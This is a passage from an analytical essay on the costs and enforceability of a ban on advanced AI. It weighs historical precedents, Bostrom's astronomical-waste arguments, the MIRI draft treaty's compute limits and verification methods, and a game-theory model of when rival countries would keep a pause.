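This moratorium was supposed to last three months. By May the government had decided to close the eight reactors for good and the other nine by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. People had come to see German reactors as more dangerous, although the reactors themselves had not changed in that respect. The episode suggests that a pause on AI may not end on schedule, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the moratorium revived a phase-out plan that Germany had adopted before.

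Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data from 2010 to 2017 to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine-learning algorithm to predict each power plant's output from demand, fuel prices, weather and available nuclear capacity, then compared its predictions with and without the closures. The closures cut nuclear output by about 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of this, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest. Wholesale electricity prices rose by only 3.9%, but carbon emissions from power plants rose by 13%, and air pollution from the extra fossil fuel killed more than 1,100 people a year.

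When Jarvis and colleagues instead used readings from pollution monitors near the plants, their estimate of the cost of these deaths fell by about half. In the published version, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) put the total cost at €3–8 billion a year, or about €40–100 for each German, mostly from air pollution deaths. They concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

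The true cost may be lower if the closures encouraged Germany to build wind and solar power. After the decision, the government raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30% to 35%. Jarvis and colleagues assume in their main estimates that renewables would have grown just as fast without the closures, but they also test a case with slower growth. Their assessment of the policy also relies on decades of experience with nuclear accidents, and no one has such experience with superintelligence.

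Despite this harm, more than 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out in a 2015 survey. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people may notice the danger of a nuclear accident much more than the harm from air pollution. A ban on AI could be popular for a similar reason, because nobody could identify the patients whom an unbuilt system would have cured.

### Japan after Fukushima

Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, so economists could compare how people in different regions responded. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that higher prices led people to use less electricity and caused more deaths in very cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in cities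 with just over a quarter of the country's population.

Neidell and colleagues compare the deaths from higher prices with the 1,232 people who died as a result of the evacuation and the roughly 130 whom radiation may eventually kill. The deaths from higher prices exceed that total only if the rest of Japan responded as the cities did, which seems likely but which they did not measure. Their estimate also omits deaths from the extra air pollution, so the full toll of the shutdown may have been higher.

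A more serious weakness of the comparison is that closing the other reactors could not save anyone who had died because of Fukushima. To judge the shutdown, we would need to know the number of people another accident might have killed, multiplied by the chance that the shutdown prevented one. The study is good evidence that caution can kill people, but it does not show that the shutdown killed more people than it could have been expected to save.

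### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is closer to the case of advanced AI than the German and Japanese examples are, because governments delayed a new technology rather than giving up one they already had. Scientists added genes to rice so that its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The scientists had a prototype in 1999, but by 2014 no country had introduced the rice.

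Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimate in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. They assumed that farmers could have begun growing the rice in 2002 and would have adopted it gradually. They also asked why a government would turn down such a cheap way of saving lives. Waiting for better information can make sense when a decision is hard to reverse, but even after allowing for this, they found that the Indian government must have seen a further cost of approval, worth at least $199 million a year. This figure measures the pressure from opponents of the rice, not the harm the rice would have done.

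Critics objected that the rice was not ready in 2002 and that other ways of supplying vitamin A already existed. In *Golden Rice* (2016), Wesseler and Zilberman replied that experienced breeders had expected it by 2002 but regulation had slowed them down. Because the rules required separate approval for each insertion of the new genes, breeders crossed one insertion into local varieties instead of trying many in parallel. Despite the alternatives, vitamin A deficiency remained common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, though it had fallen in the Philippines.

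The reply about alternatives is convincing, since pills and better diets had been available for years without solving the problem. The reply about timing is less convincing, because although regulation probably caused some of the delay, breeders' early hopes are poor evidence of when a crop would have been ready without it. If breeding would have taken several more years anyway, fewer years of life were lost to regulation. A forecast of the cures that a ban on AI would prevent has the same problem on a larger scale, because neither the AI nor the cures exist yet, even as prototypes.

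### Ozone and the value of a substitute

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cost much less than these cases might suggest. CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics, but they also destroyed the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production, and they later strengthened the treaty so that rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. Nobody had to give up refrigerators. Aerosol makers turned to propane and butane, which were cheaper, and electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water or to make boards that needed no cleaning. Asthma inhalers were harder to replace, so the treaty let manufacturers keep using CFCs in them while they tested other propellants.

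Some replacements for CFCs caused new problems. Many refrigerators and air conditioners now contain hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut their use too. Still, people could keep doing almost everything they had used CFCs for. In Germany the immediate substitute for nuclear power was coal, which also supplied electricity but killed people. In India many children had no substitute for Golden Rice.

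Substitutes can also improve after a ban begins. Companies had not perfected all the replacements for CFCs when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, and the treaty gave them a reason to do so. A phase-out with exemptions gives people time to find better substitutes, while a sudden ban, such as Germany's closure of nuclear reactors in 2011, leaves them with what is already available.

How well permitted technology could replace advanced AI depends on the use. Companies can already automate a good deal of office work with permitted systems, and solar panels can provide cheap energy. Permitted technology may not be enough for research on ageing or dementia if human scientists, even with help from narrow AI, are too slow to understand the biology.

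In Jones's model, if permitted medicine could halve the death rate as soon as advanced AI could, the only loss from a ban would be the extra growth, at 10% a year. With γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk would then fall from 29% to about 4%. Successful medical research under a ban would therefore remove most of the reason to risk building superintelligence.

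## Would a permanent ban itself be an existential catastrophe?

Better medicine could make life under a ban longer and healthier, but it might still leave humanity far short of what further technology could achieve. Some philosophers think that people or their descendants could live for billions of years around trillions of stars. If they are right, a permanent ban on advanced AI might be almost as bad as the disaster it prevents. The argument has three premises:

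1. An existential catastrophe includes any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.
2. Most of that potential depends on technology outside the safe subset.
3. Under a permanent ban, nobody ever develops that technology.

It follows that a permanent ban is an existential catastrophe.

The terms used in this argument come from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). A civilisation reaches technological maturity when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. If humanity survives but never reaches that point, Bostrom calls the result permanent stagnation and counts it, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe. His earlier paper *Existential Risks* describes something close to a permanent ban, in which a religious or ecological movement takes over the world, halts technological progress and uses surveillance to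 prevent any revolt.

A ban fits Ord's categories less neatly. He lists three: extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and a civilisation stuck in "a terrible form, with little or no value". A peaceful and comfortable world that never builds advanced AI fits none of these, though it could still fall under his general definition. He warned Fitch that institutions determined never to fail even once might overreach and, without anyone noticing, diminish humanity's potential in a different way.

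### Ten trillion stars

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has roughly 10¹³ stars, so if ten billion people could live around each, 10²³ could be alive at once. A computer drawing on one star's resources might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so computers across the supercluster could run 10³⁸ simulated minds at once. If a life lasts a century, each second's delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of more than 10¹³ potential biological lives, or about 10²⁹ simulated ones.

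On the lower estimate, ten billion people living on Earth for a billion years would realise one part in ten trillion of what was possible. Someone who simply adds up lives must therefore count a permanent ban that rules out space settlement as almost a total loss. If success with superintelligence would lead to settlement, that person should prefer a launch with a 99.9% risk of extinction to a ban that nobody could ever lift. Most people would recoil from that conclusion. Waiting until a launch was safer would be far better than either choice.

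These stakes also depend on humanity surviving long enough to settle the supercluster. *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an online digest of a paper challenging the astronomical value of reducing existential risk, describes a model in which every century carries the same risk. If that risk is 10%, humanity can expect to survive nine more centuries, and removing all the risk from the present century adds only one. If the world stayed dangerous after someone built advanced AI safely, humanity would probably never settle much of the supercluster, so a ban would give up much less. Anyone who calls a ban an existential catastrophe because it would prevent space settlement therefore has to believe that advanced AI, or something that follows it, would make later centuries very safe.

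### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay, even if every second of delay is an enormous loss. He reasoned that a delay loses only a little of a very long future, whereas an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. He claimed that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

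He did not set out the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let P be the chance that humanity eventually settles space, and L the number of years for which it could then use the galaxies. Suppose that waiting D years raises the chance by δ, and that every settled year is equally valuable. Waiting is better if

(P + δ) × (L − D) > P × L,

which means that D must be less than δL/(P + δ). If L is a billion years and the delay raises the chance of success from 99% to 100%, D can be up to ten million years. If it raises the chance from 50% to 51%, D can be nearly 20 million. Galaxies last for several billion years, so Bostrom's figure is on the low side.

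Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies move beyond humanity's reach every year, but Ord estimates the annual loss at only about one part in five billion. At that rate, losing 1% of what is reachable would take 50 million years. Ord therefore rejects a desperate rush to develop intergalactic travel.

Bostrom's two positions are compatible. A ban lifted after ten million years would forfeit about 1% of humanity's potential, while a permanent one would forfeit nearly all of it. His argument against stagnation applies only if the stagnation is permanent, and *Astronomical Waste* permits a delay far longer than anyone has proposed. That paper's title makes the two positions easier to confuse. A reference entry, also called *Astronomical waste*, notes that writers now typically use the phrase for the loss if humanity never expands, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from expanding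 late.

Even the small loss from delay depends on what determines when humanity's future ends. If the end comes at a fixed date, such as when the stars burn out, every year of delay removes a year of settlement. If progress itself causes the end, for example through a fatal invention, delay postpones the end too, and nothing is lost. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, which takes this distinction from Ord, argues that most of the value lies in futures with a fixed end date, so people should act as if theirs has one. But if a year's delay loses a billionth of the future, that advice matters only when going faster adds almost no risk.

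### Four doubtful assumptions

A critic of indefinite pauses on AI argues that *Astronomical Waste* depends on four assumptions, none of them overwhelmingly compelling. One is that value rises in proportion to resources, so that two settled galaxies are twice as good as one. Bostrom had partly answered this by noting that only some significant part of what matters has to add up this way. But if none of it does, the case against a permanent ban is much weaker. Suppose every tenfold increase in the number of lives adds the same value. A billion years on Earth would contain about 10¹⁷ lives and a billion years in the supercluster about 10³⁰, so staying on Earth would achieve 17/30, or 57%, of the possible value. In a choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would be 43%. Diminishing returns do not count against a long delay, however, because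 they make the last 1% of those lives matter even less.

The critic also objects to treating people alive today as replaceable. In Bostrom's calculation, nothing is lost if they all die and other people carry on their work. Bostrom made an exception for views that give priority to existing people. Some of them might live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, and he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below 1%. The critic's objection is serious against a ban that lasts a century, because almost everyone now alive would be dead by then. Extending the ban by another million years doesn't strengthen the objection, unless the deaths of each new generation also count.

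Another assumption is that a delay would not change the value of the civilisation that eventually settles space. Ten million years is about 50 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, and our descendants might by then be another species with very different values. The critic asks why anyone who accepts such a change would worry so much about giving AI the right values. This is a good objection to a delay of millions of years, but not to one of decades. Values may also change quickly in a world that builds advanced AI without delay.

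Finally, Bostrom gives future lives the same weight however distant they are. He says that some discounting would not change his conclusion, but the ten-million-year figure holds only if the discounting is minute. When success is already likely, raising its probability by δ justifies a delay of roughly δ/c years, where c is the share of the future's value lost with each year of waiting. Discounting, drifting values and the risk of catastrophe during the wait all increase c. The table shows the effect of each separately.

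| Cost of waiting | Share of the future lost per year | Longest delay worth one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies move out of reach | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
| Galaxies last only a billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| Natural disasters, at Ord's estimate | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 years |
| Changing values, if they cost 1% every 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 years |
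| All existential risks except AI, at Ord's estimates | 1 in 1,100 | 11 years |
| Discounting by 1% a year | 1 in 100 | 1 year |

Bostrom's percentage point of risk reduction therefore has to be what remains after subtracting the risk of the delay itself. That risk limits how long a delay is sensible, and the starlight wasted in the meantime hardly matters.

### Is advanced AI necessary, or only faster?

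A permanent ban on AI would be an existential catastrophe only if most of humanity's potential depends on AI in particular, and not just on technology in general. *The Precipice* breaks a journey to another star into four phases: accelerating, surviving the voyage, slowing down and building a base that can grow. None of these obviously requires a machine that thinks better than people do. Ord told Fitch that people would have a very long time to perfect the technology if they could survive the next few centuries.

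An essay that treats stagnation as nearly as bad as extinction takes the opposite view. Its author expects a civilisation that spans many stars to need autonomous, intelligent agents to manage self-replicating probes, make other planets habitable and help govern societies separated by light years. The author concedes that some of this may be possible without advanced AI, but thinks it too unlikely to count on. That is a guess about what human engineers could do in thousands or millions of years, especially if they enhanced their own intelligence, and nobody has good evidence either way. Interstellar settlement may also be beyond any civilisation, with or without AI, in which case a ban would forgo only what AI could do within our solar system.

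How soon ageing could be ended is similarly uncertain. One participant in an online debate guessed that a world with superintelligence might be 50 to 100 years from ending ageing and death, and a world without it more than 1,000. If so, the difference would matter enormously to everyone now alive, but 1,000 years is only a millionth of a billion-year future. The deaths of people alive today are therefore a separate reason to develop AI quickly, and they add little to an argument based on the distant future.

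The case that AI is necessary is much stronger if simulated lives count. By Bostrom's estimates, the supercluster could hold 10¹⁵ times as many simulated minds as biological people. A lasting ban would probably have to prohibit simulated minds, because a simulated scientist that someone could copy and speed up would soon amount to advanced AI. Even if biological humans reached every star under such a ban, there would be only a tiny fraction of the lives that simulation would have made possible. Someone who doubts that a simulation can be conscious, or that creating so many minds would be good, can disregard that loss.

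### Could later generations lift the ban?

Ord describes losing humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. A ban with no end date does not lock people in if they remain free to repeal it, and legislators cannot make their descendants keep it. The ban would become an existential catastrophe only if people lost the power or the will to lift it, or if something else destroyed them before they lifted it.

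The second danger is larger than it may appear. Suppose that each century there is a 10% chance that people lift the ban and build advanced AI safely. If the risk from everything else stays at 8.7% a century, the chance that they lift the ban before a catastrophe is only 54%. With a 50% chance of repeal each century, it rises to 88%. If only natural dangers remained, people would almost always lift the ban in time, even with a 10% chance of repeal each century. A reversible ban can therefore still end in catastrophe, but mostly because of the dangers it leaves in place.

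People would lose the power to lift a ban only under something more like Bostrom's world government. The critic of indefinite pauses imagines a regime that is strong enough to enforce a ban for centuries, while people gradually come to see technological stasis as natural and desirable. Ord allows for dystopias that most of their inhabitants want. The critic does not consider such a regime particularly plausible, but trying to guarantee that a ban never ends would make it more likely. Advocates of a ban can reduce the danger by keeping a legal way to repeal it and letting people argue for repeal, but they would then have to accept that a future generation might repeal it too early.

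### Is a long, good life on Earth a failure?

*The Precipice* describes humanity as a young species that could have a vast future. But a world that stayed on Earth might still end poverty, cure many diseases and support millions of generations. Its people would not feel the loss of galaxies they had never settled, just as people today do not. If that world is a catastrophe, it is one only in comparison with what might have been, and it differs morally from a world in which everyone is dead or enslaved.

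One writer on an online forum goes further and asks why people cannot accept the human condition as it was around 2010. In this future, humanity lasts for more than 10,000 years without advanced AI, contact with aliens or simulated minds, and everyone dies within about a century of being born. The writer thinks value lies in the quality of lives rather than their length or number, and that being biological, mortal and earthbound is essential to being human. On this view, turning people into software would destroy humanity, even if the software remembered them. The writer also thinks attempts to escape death would probably cause more death and suffering than they prevented. The writer would accept a guaranteed collapse of civilisation to avoid a 5% risk of extinction, because societies have recovered from collapse before. After the discussion, the writer came to doubt that anyone could stop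 technological progress permanently, but this doubt does not affect whether stopping it would be desirable.

Other participants answered that such a world would not be terrible but that other worlds could be much better, and that dying is bad. Some added that present-day civilisation may not be stable enough to last. The strongest reply is that 2010 is an arbitrary place to stop. Someone could have defended the human condition in the same terms before anaesthetics, when surgery was agony, and few people today would want to be bound by that judgement. Ord told Fitch that people could go on removing pain from their lives, and that today's best moments suggest how good ordinary experience might become.

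Still, the writer's position exposes a weak point in the argument against a permanent ban. People have to decide what is worth achieving before they can say how much potential a ban would destroy. Someone who values human life roughly as it is can accept Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe and deny that a ban would be one. A review of *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books raises a related objection, that Ord does not adequately explain why living people should make sacrifices for possible people who will never exist without those sacrifices. Someone who doesn't care whether such people come to exist would not count the empty supercluster as a loss, but would still count the years of life that people alive today would lose under a ban.

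### When preventing suffering comes first

Some people think that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. The defender of the human condition leaned toward this view and argued that a larger population means more suffering in any imperfect world. On this view, filling the galaxies with people could be the worst thing humanity ever did, and a ban that kept people on Earth might prevent a catastrophe.

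The strength of this point depends on the weight given to suffering. If a unit of suffering counts ten times as much as a unit of happiness, settling a galaxy is good only if it adds more than ten times as much happiness as suffering. Someone with these values has a strong reason to wait for evidence about what kind of civilisation would expand, but need not oppose expansion forever. A civilisation that waited on Earth could still leave later, while settlers would be very hard to call back once they had left for other stars.

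A ban would also leave existing suffering in place. Participants in the forum discussion mentioned factory farming and the suffering of wild animals, both of which could continue for as long as humanity stayed on Earth. Advanced AI might help end them or help people spread them to other planets. Anyone who prioritizes reducing suffering has to compare these possibilities, but nobody knows how likely they are.

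On the strictest version of the view, only suffering matters. A painless extinction would then be nothing to regret, because people who never exist cannot suffer. According to The New York Review of Books, Ord sometimes took comfort in that thought when he was younger. Someone who held this view could support a ban because AI might create suffering on a vast scale or kill people painfully, but not because it might end human history.

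## How long could a ban hold as computers and algorithms improve?

A ban on advanced AI can protect or waste humanity's future only while the ban holds. It gets harder to enforce over time, because chips become cheaper and researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Training a model that needs a huge data centre today may eventually take only as many computers as fit in a spare room.

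The most detailed set of rules for restraint so far is a draft treaty by four researchers at MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last decades. The treaty has unlimited duration, but the researchers expect governments to lift the halt once it is safe. Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI pursue what people intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

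### A treaty led by the United States and China

The United States and China would lead the coalition, because most leading developers are there. Each could veto the coalition's decisions and run its own checks on everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect other states to join because the two powers would press them to, and because only members could own large numbers of AI chips.

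| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keeping AI chips together outside monitored sites | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Forbidden |
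| Research on better general-purpose training, decentralised training or better AI chips | Any | Forbidden or supervised |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few private individuals. The limit also fits those on training, because someone running an unmonitored set of 16 efficiently could reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

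The upper threshold is a thousandth of the cap that Aguirre proposed in the same year, and it is below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can tell before training how dangerous a model will be, and because they wanted a buffer against improving algorithms. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the threshold by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. No treaty could retrieve those copies, but the separate limit on further training would stop people from improving them much.

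Each of these rules closes a gap in the others. Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training unless they can find the chips, so governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit and bring it under monitoring. Factories could still supply new chips in secret, so inspectors would also follow chips from the factory to the data centre. The concentration of chipmaking makes this tracking easier, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. If researchers kept improving algorithms, small clusters would become as dangerous as large ones are now, so the treaty restricts research as well as hardware.

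Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, so they try to limit the restrictions to work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, or that would help people evade inspection. Research on particular uses of AI, such as finding drugs, could continue. They think inspectors could keep track of the important researchers, because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Inspectors could focus on the smaller groups if progress depends on rare skill, but they would have to watch far more people if an amateur could stumble on a better method.

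A country that broke the rules openly would face sanctions and, if those failed, cyberattacks or military strikes on its data centres. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers may not work. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite later sanctions.

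They also concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign, that the numerical limits are guesses, and that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and America's technological lead and would risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. In 2025 they believed that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that further progress in AI could undermine it.

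The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that anyone could get much closer to superintelligence just by running existing models. Now that Claude leads part of Anthropic's AI research, inspectors would also have to watch how people use models, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would take more invasive monitoring.

### How would inspectors know?

Much of the technology for checking such a treaty is not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews the options for catching well-funded governments that try to cheat. Inspectors could start immediately with simple methods, such as visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Later, each chip might exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly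 where it was. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip, because a cheat with the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is computing. A data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun some of the logged jobs to see whether the results matched. If the log accounted for nearly all the chips' available hours, too few would remain for a forbidden training run. But the inspectors would need a computer that both the United States and China trusted with their secrets, and Scher and Thiergart say that would be hard to achieve.

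A cruder method is to slow the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot only receives questions and sends back text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with everything else. The group could then serve a chatbot but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart find this especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology. They also suggest attaching a tamper-proof processor to each chip to record or restrict its work. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

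Secret sites are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think it would be easy to find a data centre with 100,000 H100s, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult, but the treaty's limit is 16. Better distributed training would make the problem worse by letting many small sites work together as one large one.

Inspectors would therefore also interview researchers, and governments would offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. Members could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host government would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But both leading powers would have to agree to the inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and satellites.

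### More capability from the same computation

Even perfect inspection would not stop fixed limits from eroding. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given level of capability with less training compute. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, then after t years a run of C FLOP will be as good as a run today of

C × rᵗ

FLOP. The time needed to match a run that today takes M times as much compute is therefore

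t = ln M ÷ ln r.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that algorithms improve about threefold a year. Other estimates are about sixfold, and the highest range from 16-fold to 60-fold.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from people defining "the same capability" differently. One measure is how well a model predicts text, which mostly reflects the first and longest stage of training. Scores on mathematics or programming tests also reflect what developers do afterwards, such as teaching a model to reason step by step, so they can show faster improvement.

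Estimates of the rate also depend on which models are compared. A developer catching up can copy published methods and train on a larger model's answers, so the cost of repeating an achievement can fall much faster than the cost of a new one. Rates may vary by field too. In computer vision, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

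The main threat to a ban is that violators could catch up with leading companies, because they would have existing models to learn from and would want to do with a few chips what those companies have done with many. This is a reason to take the higher estimates seriously. However, building superintelligence would still require going beyond what those companies had achieved.

The table applies the formula to the treaty's limits. The slowest rate is an assumption about what a successful research ban might achieve, since nobody has tried one.

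| Improvement in algorithms per year | Time until a run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches one of 10²⁶ today | Time until it matches one of 10²⁷ today | Time until one chip can do what 16 do today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (with a research ban) | 17.6 years | 26.3 years | 10.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |
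| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 8 months |

With a threefold improvement each year, it would take just over four years for the largest run the treaty permits to match one that needs 100 times the compute today. Two years after that, it would match a run at Aguirre's much higher cap.

Regulators could respond by lowering the thresholds, which the draft lets them do quickly, but lower thresholds would forbid more ordinary hardware. If progress were threefold a year, keeping the danger constant for five years would require cutting the training limit from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in three days. If progress were 1.3-fold a year, the limit would fall only to 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take the same chips more than six months. Scher and colleagues recognise that if progress continued at its historical rate, consumers' computers would eventually become dangerous.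 They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

The research ban may therefore extend the treaty's life more than any other rule, but it is one of the hardest to check. Forbidden research may need only a few people and ordinary computers, rather than the large amount of electricity that a forbidden data centre uses.

Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of progress at threefold a year. If a ban had slowed progress to 1.3-fold a year, one secret invention of that size would use up seven and a half of the 17.6 years at once. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that limits on chips would no longer matter.

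### When hardware gets cheaper

The critic of indefinite pauses makes a similar calculation about the price of computing, which has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban on making hardware raised this price to 11 times its previous level, technical progress would bring it back down after about three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, the cost of training a given model would return to its old level in less than two years.

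The critic cites the human brain, which weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, as evidence of how far costs could eventually fall. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years, so the critic thinks people might one day train human-level AI with that much compute, which cost about $1 million in 2023. The MIRI draft's upper threshold is the same, so human-level AI might eventually fit under the limit unless regulators lowered it. The estimate is very uncertain. Bostrom assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, which would raise the estimate to 10²⁶. It also doesn't show when this could happen, because nobody has algorithms that learn as efficiently as a brain.

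The critic's arithmetic on prices applies best to a ban that only makes chips expensive. The MIRI draft limits who can have them, and a cheap chip in a monitored data centre is of little use to someone trying to break the ban. The draft would also slow the fall in costs by restricting research on better AI chips and ways of making them. But the makers of phones and games consoles would still want faster chips, and some of their improvements would help anyone building AI. To keep computing power from getting cheaper for decades, governments might have to hold back much of the electronics industry.

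### Less time to answer a breakout

Growing computing power could also weaken governments' reasons to keep their promises. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause together while each fears that the other will advance in secret. If the trailing country cheats, the leading country can restart its own programme, but it has to discover the cheating and act before it is overtaken. The time it has to do this shrinks during a pause even if nobody cheats.

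In the main example, the follower starts six months behind the leader. It can advance through its own research and by picking up ideas that spread from the leader. Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that spreading ideas close each month. If the leader stops and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

months. Borrowed ideas help most while the gap is wide. As it narrows, there is less left to borrow, and the follower has to cover the last stretch by its own research. This is why a follower that is only six months behind needs about 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped.

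Now suppose that both countries pause but keep installing chips, so that their computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research goes twice as fast with four times the compute. A country that starts cheating a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as at the beginning. The gap has not changed, but the follower needs only 8.6 months to close it, or 5.7 months if it starts cheating after two years.

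A shorter window requires more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. To find out when, Gan gives each outcome a value that is the same for both countries.

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

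Let m be the average rate, per month, at which monitoring would expose a cheat, and w the length of the response window in months. A cheat escapes detection during the window with probability e^(−mw), and otherwise ends up in a race. A country will keep its promise if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)),

which means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Pausing together is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth.

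| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

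Matched safety research makes a shared pause less likely to end in catastrophe, so both countries have more to lose by cheating. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation in the example lasts almost to the end of the 36-month pause. After month 31.8, a country that cheated would no longer have time to overtake the leader before the leader restarted on schedule. Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposal that Gan uses as a test case, would need a five-year pause.

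Gan chose the values and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and some of the other assumptions are doubtful, so these dates are not forecasts. In the example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader during the pause, but the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting. Cheating would therefore benefit the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

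The monitoring standard is also low. The minimum needed for deterrence exposes only 32% of cheats in time, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. But a government that thought one successful breakout could kill everyone would want much better odds. Exposing 95% of cheats in time would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, which neither country in the example would pay for.

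Fear of catastrophe can also weaken deterrence. The values in the game assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but Gan bases the rest of the model on a scenario with an 80% chance. At 80%, a leading country that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible at first. Cooperation is therefore possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less deadly.

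A government that agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares would find it even harder to threaten a race. It would need another way to respond to cheating, such as the sanctions, sabotage and military strikes in the MIRI draft, which this game does not include.

### If the number of chips stopped growing

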